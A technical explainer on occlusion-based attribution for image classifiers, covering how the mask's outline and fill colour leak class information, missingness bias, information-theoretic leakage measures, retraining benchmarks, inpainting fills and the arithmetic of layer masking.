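# Separating mask shape from removed content when parts of an image are occluded to explain a classifier

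## Why hiding an object can still reveal it

Occlusion-based attribution is a way of explaining what an image classifier does. An image classifier is a trained program that assigns a photograph a probability for each of a fixed list of classes, such as "pomeranian", "tennis ball" or "sunglasses". To find out which parts of a photograph matter for one of those probabilities, a researcher hides a part, runs the classifier again, and takes the fall in the probability as a measure of that part's importance. The method needs only the classifier's outputs, so it works on nearly any model.

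A classifier processes the colour and outline of a mask along with the rest of the image. If the mask has the same outline as the object it hides, the class probability may hardly fall, however much the object matters to the prediction.

### The occlusion score

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) describes the best-known early version of the method. Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether a convolutional network (a classifier that slides small filters across the image) locates the object or relies on its surroundings. They moved a grey square across each photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. In a picture of a Pomeranian, that probability dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball in the picture stayed visible, the top label became "tennis ball". The square had the same outline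 at every position, so its outline could not reveal the dog.

In symbols, let f(x) be the classifier's score for the chosen class on an image x. Let M be a mask, the set of pixels hidden in one test, written as an array with 1 at each hidden pixel and 0 elsewhere. The importance of the region is then

f(x) − f(x with M hidden).

Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond*, write the second image as x ⊙ (1 − M), where ⊙ multiplies the arrays pixel by pixel. That sets every hidden pixel to zero. But zero is a colour like any other, usually black or grey depending on how the software scales its inputs. An ordinary image array has no entry that means "nothing here", so something has to go in the hole. Call it the fill, b. The image that the classifier receives is really

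(1 − M) ⊙ x + M ⊙ b.

Repeating the test over many masks gives a heatmap of scores. More elaborate methods also run the classifier on images with regions masked. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) masks random combinations of regions and fits a linear model whose weights serve as the importance scores. Methods based on Shapley values, a concept from game theory, average the effect of masking a region over many combinations of the others.

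In an invented example, a classifier gives "sunglasses" a probability of 0.92 for a photograph of someone on a beach in dark sunglasses. A researcher covers the glasses with an object mask, a black shape that follows their outline exactly. The probability falls to 0.70, so the glasses score 0.22. When the researcher hides a patch of the beach instead, the probability falls to 0.62, so the beach scores 0.30. By these scores, the beach matters more to the class "sunglasses" than the sunglasses do.

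The classifier still gives 0.70 because a black, sunglasses-shaped hole in the middle of a face looks much like sunglasses. Suppose it could run on the visible pixels alone, with no hole and no paint, and would then give 0.10. Removing the glasses would then lower the output by 0.82, and the occlusion score captures only roughly a quarter of that drop. The researcher is also likely to credit the face and the beach with evidence that came from the hole, since the classifier still outputs "sunglasses" when the glasses are supposedly gone.

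### Content, fill and shape

Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, also use sunglasses as their example, and they separate three things masking does to an image. Masking removes content, introduces a new colour where the content was, and introduces a shape, the outline of the mask. The resulting changes in output can be called the content effect, fill effect and mask-shape effect, respectively.

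In the invented example, suppose the same number of black pixels, arranged so that their outline suggested nothing in particular, would leave the probability at 0.06. Losing the content then lowers the probability from 0.92 to 0.10, the black paint lowers it further to 0.06, and the revealing outline raises it to 0.70. These changes of −0.82, −0.04 and +0.64 add up to the measured fall of 0.22.

These effects are harder to separate in real measurements. A standard convolutional network cannot run on the visible pixels alone, so nobody observes the 0.10 directly. Measuring the 0.06 requires a mask arrangement with an uninformative outline, which the broken mask (an object mask cut into quarters that trade places) is meant to provide. Fill and shape also interact. Black fill in the shape of sunglasses is persuasive because sunglasses are often black, and pink fill with the same outline would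 presumably be less so. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that class information leakage, where evidence about the correct class comes from the mask and not the visible pixels, is worse when the fill resembles the object. Their examples include sunglasses under a black fill and obelisks, which are generally grey.

The same interaction can also favor a wrong class. With black fill, their classifier often mistook the prairie grouse for a black grouse, a related bird, because the hole kept the outline of a grouse and the fill made it black.

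Shape alone can carry class information. *Learning Fourier shapes to probe the geometric world of deep neural networks* (2025) describes an experiment in which a search procedure adjusted a plain grey-scale shape to maximize a classifier's confidence in a chosen class. Because the procedure selected for shapes that raise confidence, the experiment does not show how often the silhouettes of ordinary objects do so.

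Mask shape can also hurt accuracy. In the standard example, Balasubramanian and Feizi divided 224 × 224 pixel images into 16 × 16 pixel squares and progressively blacked them out, either in random order or starting with the most salient, meaning those that mattered most for the correct class according to a separate set of saliency maps. Removing the most salient squares first did less damage than random removal, the opposite of what one would expect. Averaged over the whole range from nothing hidden to everything hidden, the accuracy of ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, was 0.340 with the most salient squares removed first and 0.181 with random removal. Their explanation is that salient squares tend to lie next to each other and merge into one blob, while random squares scatter into a black grid that looks like a maze or a crossword puzzle.

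Scattered squares also cut up every part of the picture and create many artificial edges, so the likeness to a crossword may not fully explain the result. Hiding the same squares by layer masking, which makes each layer of the network process only the unmasked region, restored the expected order, with values of 0.484 for salient squares first and 0.577 for random order. The loss of content therefore cannot explain the result, because both comparisons removed the same content and differed only in how they treated the holes.

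### Missingness bias

The crossword example first appeared in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022), which also named the general problem. Missingness is the absence of a feature from an input, and missingness bias is a systematic distortion of predictions caused by the way missing pixels are represented. In the paper's opening example, a ResNet-50 classifies an image of a flatworm with some squares blacked out. It predicts "crossword puzzle", "jigsaw puzzle" or "cliff dwelling", depending on which squares are missing.

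To measure the effect, they took 10,000 images from the validation set of ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They removed 16 × 16 squares step by step, either in random order, most salient first or least salient first. For the ResNet-50, they painted the squares black. They compared it with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size. A transformer turns each square of the image into a separate unit, called a token, and can process any number of tokens. This allowed them to use token dropping, which leaves the hidden squares out of the input instead of filling them in.

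They first looked at which classes the models predicted overall. On intact images, the ResNet's predictions were spread fairly evenly over the classes. When squares were removed, its predictions concentrated on a few classes unrelated to the photographs, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton, while the transformer's stayed spread out. They then counted how often predictions changed. The ResNet's changed quickly even when the least salient squares were removed first, which is hard to explain by lost content. Finally, they used distances in WordNet, a database of word meanings, to check whether the new predictions were related to the old ones. With a quarter of the image removed, the ResNet's predictions were largely unrelated to the picture. When the transformer's prediction changed, it tended to move to a related class.

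The main comparison changes both the architecture and the treatment of the holes. An appendix separates their effects by also testing the transformer on blacked-out pixels. The transformer still did much better than the ResNet on all three measures, and better again with token dropping, so both differences contribute, and a good part of the transformer's advantage doesn't come from avoiding the fill. The bias isn't specific to black either. Jain and colleagues got closely similar results for the ResNet when they filled the holes with the dataset's mean colour, a random colour for each image or a random colour for each pixel. Blurring reduced the bias, but a blurred region still reveals information about what was in it.

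This seriously affected attribution. They ran LIME on the ResNet with eight different fill colours and found that the top-ranked regions agreed across colours barely more than random explanations did. They also tested explanations by deleting the top-ranked squares and checking whether the prediction changed. For the ResNet, a random ranking did about as well on this test as LIME's. Valois, Niinuma and Fukui (2023) point out in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* that when the score drops, the region may have been important, or the occluded image may simply be unlike anything in the training data.

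Transformers can also show missingness bias if they receive painted pixels. *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) shows a vision transformer that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but switches to "healthy" when irrelevant squares are blacked out, even though the tumour is still visible. The paper measures the bias as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the frequencies of the predicted classes on masked images and on intact ones. This divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, so it grows if masking pushes many scans towards "healthy".

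### Object-shaped holes

This way of measuring the bias suits scattered squares, but it can miss the bias in the sunglasses example. If every object mask in a test set leaked its class so well that the classifier kept giving the correct answer, the class frequencies would not change and the divergence would be zero. Counting changed predictions has the same limit. An unchanged prediction is a good sign when the mask removes a few unimportant squares, but when it removes the object itself, the mask's shape may have revealed the class. Missingness bias in the broad sense includes masks that leak the right class and masks that pull predictions away from it, but the evidence that made the idea known comes mostly from the second kind.

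Jain and colleagues came closest to hiding whole objects in a further experiment on 21,634 photographs containing people. They removed rectangles containing the people, except for areas that belonged to other objects, and checked whether the predictions for those objects stayed the same. They left the class "person" out of the comparison, so the experiment could not show whether a classifier would still predict "person" from the hole left behind.

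Object-shaped holes used to be fairly rare in attribution. LIME by default cuts an image into superpixels, which are patches of similar colour and texture. These seldom coincide with a whole object, and the outline of half a dog's flank reveals little about what was removed. Segmentation models changed this by finding objects and tracing their edges. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) replaced LIME's superpixels with regions from one such model, Segment Anything (SAM), because people find explanations in terms of whole objects easier to read. In one of its examples, a single region covers an entire airliner. Filling that region with the mean colour or black, as is usual, leaves an airliner-shaped hole, and the silhouette becomes more complete as the segmentation becomes more exact. Exact masks are now very easy to get. *SAM 3* (2025), from Meta Superintelligence Labs, returns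 a mask for every instance of whatever a short phrase describes, such as "yellow school bus".

An exact mask can hide the sunglasses alone, whereas a rectangle would also hide part of the nose, and the score would then reflect the loss of both. But exact masks do not always work better. In *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, Goldshmidt (2025) hid objects with SAM masks to explain models that answer questions about images in free text. Exact masks were worse at picking out the relevant object than a hybrid of box and outline. Goldshmidt attributes this to recognisable silhouettes, which could still reveal the hidden objects to the models. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison did not isolate the effect of the outline, and these models are not classifiers.

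Researchers also use object masks to evaluate attribution methods. In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) needed a ground truth for how much a concept, such as a kind of object, matters to a classifier. For one of their two datasets, they used a segmentation model to trace every instance of the concept, filled the traced regions with black, and treated the resulting drop in probability as the concept's true importance. They acknowledge in an appendix that a flat black patch can be salient to a model regardless of what it replaces. The patch's outline can also leak information about the hidden object. Where this happens, an attribution method that matched their ground truth perfectly would reproduce the leakage too.

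## Checking how much the mask alone says about the class

A mask's outline can reveal the class only if masks for different classes look different. A researcher can check this without running the classifier under study by training a new classifier to predict the class from the masks alone, as black-and-white images. If the new classifier beats chance on masks not used in training, the masks carry class information.

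### A classifier that never sees a photograph

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, ran this check on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes such as aeroplane, dog and truck. They were studying a common test of attribution methods, which hides the pixels a method ranks highest and measures how far accuracy falls. Their masks therefore marked the top-ranked pixels of each image rather than tracing objects.

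For each of eight attribution methods, they trained a ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, on the method's binary masks alone. Two of the methods were basic. Integrated Gradients adds up a classifier's gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, and Guided Backpropagation uses a modified gradient. The other six combined one of these with SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad² or VarGrad, which pool explanations over noisy copies of the image.

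The network's accuracy reached almost 80% with masks from Integrated Gradients plus SmoothGrad, compared with about 85% for a ResNet-18 trained on the full photographs and 10% for guessing. So the positions of the highly ranked pixels predicted the class nearly as well as the photographs did.

Part of that information may be the object's outline, since highly ranked pixels tend to lie on the object. But the masks also came from explanations of a classifier that had already processed the image, so they may carry traces of its prediction. The experiment does not separate these two sources. Object masks come from a person or a segmentation model, so the 80% figure does not transfer to them, and anyone using object masks has to run the check on their own set. A high score would not show whether the class information comes from the mask's outline, its size or its position in the frame.

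### Splitting the information in a masked image

To work out how this information gets into a test's result, Rong and colleagues use mutual information, the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Uncertainty is measured in bits. Two equally likely classes make one bit of uncertainty, and ten make about 3.3. If H(C) is the uncertainty about the class C, and H(C|x) is what remains on average after seeing x, then

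I(x;C) = H(C) − H(C|x).

Mutual information limits how accurate any classifier can be. For two equally likely classes, Rong and colleagues give bounds on the accuracy of the best possible classifier. With half a bit of mutual information, its accuracy must be between 75% and about 89%. A known accuracy also implies a minimum amount of information. By Fano's inequality, a standard result that connects error rates to uncertainty, 80% accuracy over ten equally frequent classes requires at least about 2 of the 3.3 bits needed to determine the class. The masks in the experiment carried roughly that much or more.

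Now let M be the mask and x′ the image after hiding and filling. Someone who gets to see both can learn about the class in either order. Starting with the mask, they learn I(C;M) from it and then I(C;x′|M) from the image, where the bar means "given that M is already known". Starting with the image, they learn I(x′;C) and then I(C;M|x′). The total has to be the same, so

I(x′;C) = I(C;x′|M) + I(C;M) − I(C;M|x′).

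The term on the left is the *evaluation outcome*, the class information in the masked image, which determines how well a newly trained classifier could do. The three terms on the right are:

- *feature information*, I(C;x′|M): what the masked image adds for someone who already knows the mask
- *mask information*, I(C;M): what the mask says about the class by itself
- the *mitigator*, I(C;M|x′): what the mask would still add for someone who has already seen the masked image

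Rong and colleagues use the term "class information leakage" for cases where the mask information is larger than the mitigator. The outcome is then higher than the feature information alone would make it.

Their example is a task with two classes, in which a classifier has to say whether an object is on the left or the right of the image. A sensible attribution method marks the object, and the test hides it under a constant colour. Suppose the two sides are equally common. The mask settles the class, so the mask information is 1 bit. Someone who knows the mask has nothing left to learn from the image, so the feature information is 0. The hole is in plain view, so someone who has seen the masked image learns nothing more from the mask, and the mitigator is 0 too:

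1 = 0 + 1 − 0.

The object is gone, and a classifier trained on these images can still be right every time.

A different fill changes the last term. If the fill replaced the object with background so convincingly that the hole disappeared, the masked image would carry no information about the side. The mask itself would still reveal the side, so the mitigator would be 1 bit and the sum would be 0 = 0 + 1 − 1. The mask information is the same in both cases, but it affects the outcome only if the masked image reveals it.

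The identity is less helpful when the mask and the visible pixels carry the same evidence. Suppose the fill is seamless but the object's shadow stays visible. The shadow reveals the side, and the sum is again 1 = 0 + 1 − 0, as with the constant fill. The formal definition counts this as leakage, although a classifier could get the answer from the shadow without detecting the hole. This overlap must be common with object masks, because backgrounds often hint at the object. For example, a road suggests a car, and so does a car's outline. The leakage term can therefore include evidence that the visible pixels provide without the mask.

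### Recovering the mask from the image

A constant fill preserves information about the mask because a network can detect which pixels are hidden. If every hidden pixel has the same value, and that value is rare elsewhere in the photograph, marking the pixels with that value recovers the mask almost perfectly. Rong and colleagues call a fill *invertible* if both the mask and the visible pixels can be recovered from the filled image. The mitigator is then exactly zero, because the mask adds no information to the filled image.

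They tested this by training a network with three convolutional layers to predict whether each pixel was original or filled. Its error rate was close to zero on CIFAR-10 images with a constant fill. Together with the mask-only result, this suggests that leakage was substantial, because the masks held a lot of class information and the fill did almost nothing to hide them.

Stopping the leak without changing the masks requires a fill that makes them hard to recover. Rong and colleagues call this condition *minimally revealing imputation* (imputation means filling in missing values). The filled image should carry no information about the mask among images of the same class, and as little as possible over all images. The mitigator then roughly cancels the mask information. They could not require zero over all images, because a mask and an image that both depend on the class must share some information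 about it. Their own fill, which interpolates from neighbouring pixels and adds a little noise, made the filled pixels much harder to detect and greatly changed how the tests ranked attribution methods.

An object mask is harder for any fill than the randomly hidden pixels in the detection test, because pixels in the middle of a large hole have no original neighbours to estimate them from. A fill that passes the test may still leave a visible patch in the shape of a dog.

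### What the frozen classifier does with it

A mask-only classifier shows what a network could learn from masks if it were trained on them. Occlusion-based attribution usually explains a frozen classifier, which has finished training on ordinary photographs. That classifier may not use the information in the masks, and Rong and colleagues' results show how much what it uses can differ from what a network could learn. They replaced the pixels ranked highest by Integrated Gradients plus SmoothGrad, the method whose masks had given almost 80% accuracy, with a constant colour. They then measured the accuracy of the original classifier and of a new one trained on the masked images.

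| Pixels hidden | Accuracy after retraining | Accuracy of the frozen classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 74.9% | 44.1% |
| 50% | 75.0% | 14.7% |
| 90% | 65.2% | 10.9% |

With 90% of the pixels hidden, the frozen classifier was barely better than guessing, while a retrained network got almost two thirds of the same kind of images right. The images therefore still contained class information that the frozen classifier could not turn into correct answers. Even so, the holes may well have pushed its predictions towards wrong classes.

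These masks are mostly scattered specks that resemble nothing in a normal photograph, but a frozen classifier may already respond to the solid black silhouette of an object mask as it does to a dark object. Neither the mask-only score nor this table measures how strong that response is. In the prairie grouse example, black fill made the frozen classifier predict "black grouse", whereas a mask-only network might have learned to link the same outline to the right bird.

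Even when a mask-only score is at chance, masks can change a classifier's output a great deal, though not in a way that favours the correct class. When Jain and colleagues blacked out random squares, the positions of the squares were unrelated to the class, so no network could have predicted the class from them. Their ResNet-50's predictions still shifted towards "crossword puzzle".

A low score can also come from poor training. A network may miss a pattern because it is too small or has seen too few masks, so its accuracy gives only a lower bound on the information in the masks. The CIFAR-10 results may be an example. The retrained networks in the table reached at most 75.0%, below the mask-only network's best, even though their inputs included the visible pixels as well as the mask, which a constant fill leaves readable.

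The check is therefore most useful as a warning. A high score means that the masks could leak the class, so the accuracy of a network trained on images masked this way is not a reliable measure of the remaining content.

### How retraining teaches a network to read masks

A classifier trained on intact photographs may fail on masked ones simply because they look strange, so researchers have often trained a new classifier on masked images. ROAR (Remove and Retrain), a benchmark that Hooker and colleagues published in 2019, hides the top-ranked pixels in both the training and test images, then trains a new classifier on the masked training images. Because the new classifier has been trained on masked images, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost content.

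The retrained classifier learns from thousands of masked images paired with correct labels. If the masks differ between classes, the classifier can reliably predict the label from the mask, and training reinforces whatever improves its predictions. Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, describe the retrained model as exploiting a spurious correlation between mask and label, so its accuracy no longer measures how much information the image has lost. The original classifier may not have used the mask this way. Retraining makes the holes familiar to the network, but it can also teach the network to predict the class from them.

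Rong and colleagues describe an extreme hypothetical case for a version of the test that hides the least important pixels first. A useless attribution method starts hiding pixels from the top of the image for one class and from the bottom for the other. A retrained network can tell the classes apart by where the hidden pixels are, so accuracy stays perfect and the method gets the best possible score.

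The same thing would happen if a classifier were fine-tuned on photographs with object-shaped holes to get it used to them. It would learn to predict "sunglasses" from a sunglasses-shaped hole, so hiding the sunglasses would lower the probability of that class even less than before fine-tuning.

Training on masks that are independent of the image avoids this. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, divide each image into a grid and delete one randomly chosen patch in half of the training images. The choice of patch doesn't depend on the image or its label, so I(C;M) = 0 and the network can't learn anything about the class from the mask. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 this way changed its accuracy on intact images only slightly, from 76.1% to 76.9%. When they deleted whichever patch hurt accuracy most, the fine-tuned network scored 54.0%, compared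 with 41.9% before fine-tuning.

Their guarantee holds because the test also deletes patches from a fixed grid. They rule out masks based on image content, such as segmentation masks, because these could leak class information again. Their method therefore can't measure the effect of hiding exactly one whole object. It also explains the fine-tuned network, which may not behave quite like the original.

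### When the choice of pixels encodes the answer

The worst leaks occur when one network chooses which pixels to show and a second network learns to classify from those choices. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) examined several explanation methods built this way. One of them, L2X, had to explain images of handwritten digits by selecting a single pixel out of 784. The second network classified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time from that pixel, which was often part of the black background. The first network had classified the digit itself and encoded the answer in the pixel's position.

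To expose the code, they trained a separate classifier on images in which every pixel had a 50% chance of being hidden. Because this classifier had never seen L2X's choices, it could not have learned what those choices stood for. Given the same single pixels, it was right 11.4% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would be. They call this evaluation EVAL-X.

A classifier trained on random masks would in theory ignore the mask and predict from the visible pixels alone. This is less certain in practice for object masks. If each pixel is hidden independently with probability one half, a solid hole the size of a dog almost never appears in training, so how the classifier handles one depends on how well it generalises.

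A mask can also leak the class when it is computed using the class label. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove that an explanation computed for the true label can predict that label better than the complete input does, because it can leave out evidence against the label. In their example, a patient has a 55% chance of returning to hospital. The discharge note includes "denies chest pain", and an explanation that drops the word "denies" can make the chance look like 80%. Computing the explanation for the model's predicted label instead avoids leaking the true one on average, but can make the predicted class look more likely than it is.

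Object masks carry a similar risk. A photograph labelled "tennis ball" may also contain a dog. If a researcher uses a segmentation model to mask the object named by the label, the label determines whether the ball or the dog is hidden, so the mask contains information about the label. Masking each object in turn, whatever the label, would avoid this leak, but the outlines could still reveal something about the class.

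Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, worked out exactly when a choice of pixels leaks nothing. The probability of showing a given set of pixels may depend only on the values of those pixels, not on the label or anything hidden. Their smallest example has two independent inputs, each 0 or 1, and a label that is their sum. The selector shows only the first input when both are 1, only the second when exactly one of them is 1, and neither when both are 0. A reader who knows this rule can always tell the label from which inputs are shown, although more than half of the values are hidden.

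A grey square that slides over every position meets their condition because its position does not depend on the picture. An object mask almost never meets it, because its outline follows the pixels it hides and can rarely be determined from the surroundings alone. Leakage in this sense is therefore inherent in using exact object masks, though the amount varies.

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) measures what the mask reveals about the label by comparing the label's probability given the visible values with its probability given those values and the fact that the method chose to show them. If the two differ, the explanation is *encoding*. If a visible shadow already identifies the label, the two probabilities are the same, so the shadow does not count as encoding.

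They tested this on images made of four patches, in which a coloured patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label, "dog" or "cat". One encoding explanation showed only the picture that set the label and hid the coloured patch that selected it. Its ROAR score was 0.69, the same as the complete explanation's. Its EVAL-X score was lower than the complete explanation's (−0.41 against −0.34), but higher than that of a non-encoding explanation that always showed the same patch (−0.61). Their score, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for the information in the choice of patch itself. This lowered the encoding explanation's score to −0.87, below the non-encoding one. The penalty has to be estimated with trained networks, so it can be wrong in the same ways as a mask-only classifier.

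Puli and colleagues also point out that such scores can describe either the data or a model, depending on whether the labels come from the world or from the model's own outputs. For a frozen image classifier, the relevant score uses the model's outputs, but it still measures what the choice of pixels reveals about the classifier's answer on the intact image. Measuring how the classifier reacts to the hole requires running it on the masked image.

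If the masks cannot change, only the fill can be adjusted. *Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026; unrelated to the similarly titled paper by Tokas and colleagues) describes how a fixed fill becomes a signal. Suppose an ice-cream stall makes sales only when the temperature is at least 25 °C. Two networks trained together can learn a code in which the first replaces the temperature with 0 on every warm day and the second treats 0 as warm. The second network then predicts sales perfectly, while the explanation lists temperature as unimportant on those days. This leak would be impossible if filled inputs followed the same distribution as real ones, because the second network could not distinguish them.

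Sampling such replacements is difficult, so they draw each hidden value at random from that feature's values across the dataset. This worked in their experiments, which were mostly on tables of numbers. In a photograph, drawing every pixel independently would fill the hole with coloured static and leave the hole's outline as easy to see as before.

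## Choosing what replaces the hidden pixels

A researcher can paint the hidden region a flat colour, blur it, estimate it from the surrounding pixels or have a generative model fill it. Layer masking and token dropping instead change how the classifier runs, so that it never receives a filled region. With all of these methods, the mask's outline may still reach the classifier, though not always by the same route.

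### Flat colours and blur

Black and grey fills both leave the mask's outline visible. Grey, usually the mean colour of ImageNet, is a slightly less unusual input for a classifier. In Balasubramanian and Feizi's random-squares test, changing from black to grey raised the ResNet-50's average accuracy over all amounts of hiding (the area under its accuracy curve) from 0.181 to 0.240. Layer masking reached 0.577, so changing the fill colour recovers only a small part of the lost accuracy.

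Blurring has a different weakness, which is that it preserves some of the hidden content. Jain and colleagues used a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 10 pixels, and they could still roughly tell by eye what was in photographs that had been blurred entirely. Blurred sunglasses, for example, become a dark smudge of about the right shape. The smudge comes from the object's own pixels, so it remains even if the mask is a large rectangle. The other fills remove the object's outline as long as the mask's shape doesn't reveal it.

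### Estimating the hole from its surroundings

Rong and colleagues' noisy linear fill relies on neighbouring pixels being alike. In CIFAR-10, the correlation is 0.89 between directly adjacent pixels and 0.82 between diagonal neighbours. The fill sets each hidden pixel to a weighted average of the eight pixels around it, with a weight of 1/6 for each direct neighbour and 1/12 for each diagonal one. If the four direct neighbours are all 12 and the four diagonal ones all 6, the hidden pixel becomes 4 × 12/6 + 4 × 6/12 = 10. Where hidden pixels touch, each appears in the others' equations, so the method solves all the equations together. It then adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to keep a network from detecting the filled pixels as exact averages.

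When the top-ranked half of the pixels in CIFAR-10 images was hidden, switching from a constant colour to the noisy linear fill raised a frozen classifier's accuracy from 14.7% to 45.6% and lowered a retrained network's from 75.0% to 67.5%. Both changes make sense if the noisy linear fill looks more natural and also hides the mask better, so that a retrained network can learn less from the mask's shape.

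Before noise is added, every filled value is an average, so it lies between the darkest and brightest pixels on the hole's rim. An object-sized hole therefore becomes a smooth patch, which may be nearly invisible on a plain wall but stands out on a lawn.

A second problem arises if the mask is slightly too small and leaves a thin border of the sunglasses uncovered. The fill then spreads the border's dark colour across the hole and partly restores the sunglasses. Any method that estimates the hidden pixels from those at the edge of the hole has this weakness.

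### Inpainting can redraw the object

A generative model can add texture as well as colour. Rong and colleagues tried GAIN, which trains one network to fill holes and another to spot the filled pixels. Its fills were harder to detect than the linear ones. With half of the pixels hidden, the frozen classifier's accuracy rose to 66.6%, about four points below that of a retrained network. But GAIN drew patterns on a dog's coat that were not in the original photograph. More natural images and invented evidence could both have raised accuracy, and the 66.6% figure does not separate their effects.

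Most newer inpainting systems are diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise from it step by step. In occlusion tests, these models may put the hidden object back, a problem that researchers who build tools for deleting objects from photographs have run into repeatedly.

*Outline-Guided Object Inpainting with Diffusion Models* (2024) describes a Stable Diffusion inpainting model that failed to remove a car because the mask left a small part of it visible. The paper attributes this to the model's training on filling in patches of images, which taught it to extend any object at the edge of the patch. The paper then uses this behavior to create new versions of objects for training data. According to *Inpainting-Driven Mask Optimization for Object Removal* (2024), a mask that is slightly too small spoils the result, while one that extends slightly past the object does little harm.

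An inpainting model usually receives the mask as an input, so it can use the mask's shape even when the mask is perfectly accurate. *Mask Consistency Regularization in Object Removal* (2025) calls this mask-shape bias. The model uses the outline to infer what belongs in the hole and draws something that fits, in the worst case the object that the user wanted to remove. *OmniEraser* (2025) reports that earlier methods had the same fault and drew a new object in the shape of the old one. OmniEraser's training randomly enlarges masks, shrinks them, replaces them with boxes or leaves them unchanged, which should make the outline a less reliable clue.

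PowerPaint, introduced in *A Task is Worth One Word* (Zhuang et al., 2023), has a setting that controls how closely a new object follows the mask's shape. Zhuang et al. also found that diffusion models tend to copy nearby objects into a hole, which they attribute to self-attention, the mechanism that lets one part of an image draw on any other. So a generator might redraw a hidden sheep because the rest of the flock is visible, whatever the mask's shape.

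These findings are good evidence that a generator can redraw a removed object when the hole has the object's shape, but they do not establish how often this would happen with another generator or set of masks. They also show that the detection test from the previous section, which measures whether a network can tell filled pixels from original ones, can miss this failure. A generator that fills a sunglasses-shaped hole with realistic sunglasses would pass the test, even though the outline determined the class. Looking at the filled images, or running an object detector on them, would catch the failure more directly.

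Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, used inpainting to measure how much classifiers rely on backgrounds. They traced the labelled objects in ImageNet photographs with Segment Anything, filled them in with LaMa, an inpainting model, and recorded how often a classifier still named the right class. To keep the edges of objects from affecting the fill, they first enlarged each mask with a 15-pixel kernel, which adds about seven pixels on every side. They found that classes such as snorkel and volleyball kept high accuracy, which they attribute to cues in the background. This is plausible for snorkels because the background is often water. But accuracy would also be higher if LaMa had redrawn part of an object or left its shadow, so it measures background reliance only to the extent that the objects were fully removed. The reports of diffusion models redrawing removed objects may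 not apply to LaMa, which is not a diffusion model.

### How layer masking works

Layer masking is designed to avoid inventing content for the hidden pixels. It runs an ordinary convolutional network without retraining, but tracks at every layer which positions are visible. Let V = 1 − M, so that V is 1 at visible positions and 0 at hidden ones. Each layer receives V along with the image or the previous layer's output.

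The method first sets all hidden positions to zero, which erases their content. These zeros would create a sharp false edge where a filter overlaps the boundary of the hole, so neighbour padding fills the hole from the rim inwards. In each round, every hidden position that touches a known one takes the average of its known neighbours, including diagonal ones, and then counts as known. A layer whose filters are k positions wide gets k rounds.

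The layer then runs as usual. The method updates V by max pooling, which takes the largest value in each window, with the same window size and step as the layer. An output position is therefore visible if its filter covered at least one visible input. Discarding every output whose filter touched the hole would be stricter, but the visible area would shrink at each layer until little of the image was left.

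A grid of 5 × 5 pixels shows the arithmetic. The middle nine pixels are hidden:

```
10   10   10   10   20
10    ?    ?    ?   20
10    ?    ?    ?   20
10    ?    ?    ?   20
10   10   10   10   20
```

In the first round, the upper right hidden pixel has five visible neighbours, two of 10 and three of 20, so it becomes 80/5 = 16. The one below it touches only 20s and becomes 20. The central pixel has no visible neighbours and has to wait. In the second round it takes the average of the eight new values around it, 102/8 = 12.75:

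```
10   10   10      10   20
10   10   10      16   20
10   10   12.75   20   20
10   10   10      16   20
10   10   10      10   20
```

Now apply a simple 3 × 3 edge filter that subtracts the pixel on the left from the pixel on the right and gives the other pixels no weight. It fits in nine places and produces

```
0      6    10
2.75   –    7.25
0      6    10
```

Max pooling marks the central output as hidden because all nine pixels in its window were hidden. It keeps the other eight outputs. If the hole had been filled with zeros, every row of the output would have been −10, 0, 20. The −10 is a false edge where the flat area on the left meets the hole.

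Near the end of the network, global average pooling reduces each map of outputs to a single number. If one of a map's nine positions is hidden and the other eight outputs sum to 42, counting the hidden position as zero would give an average of 42/9, or about 4.67. Layer masking divides this by the visible share, 8/9, and gets 5.25, the average of the eight visible outputs. Without this rescaling, a bigger hole would weaken all the signals that reach the final layer.

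### The outline still affects layer masking

Balasubramanian and Feizi conclude that layer masking makes the output insensitive to both the hidden content and the shape of the mask. The method guarantees insensitivity to the hidden content because it sets the hidden values to zero before any filter runs, but it doesn't guarantee insensitivity to the mask's shape, since the mask determines the padded values.

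Suppose the mask in the grid above also hides the fourth pixel of the top row, a 10. The upper right pixel of the original hole then has one fewer visible neighbour, so its padded value rises from 16 to 70/4 = 17.5. This raises the filter's output at the top centre from 6 to 7.5. The filter gives the newly hidden pixel no weight, so the new outline changed the output only through the padding. The effect depends on how much the surrounding pixels vary, because if all the visible pixels were equal, the padding would match them whatever the outline.

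The mask also determines which positions stay visible. In ResNet-50, the first layer's filters are 7 pixels wide and move two pixels at a time. Under the max-pooling rule, a hole 100 pixels wide leaves 47 hidden positions across after that layer, and 22 or 23 after the pooling layer that follows. After that, the network adds each block's output to its input, and layer masking counts a sum as visible only if both parts are, which stops the hole from closing. Two or three of the seven columns in the final map are still hidden, too few to show a detailed outline. But the earlier maps are much finer, and their filters keep running over the padded edge of an object-shaped hole.

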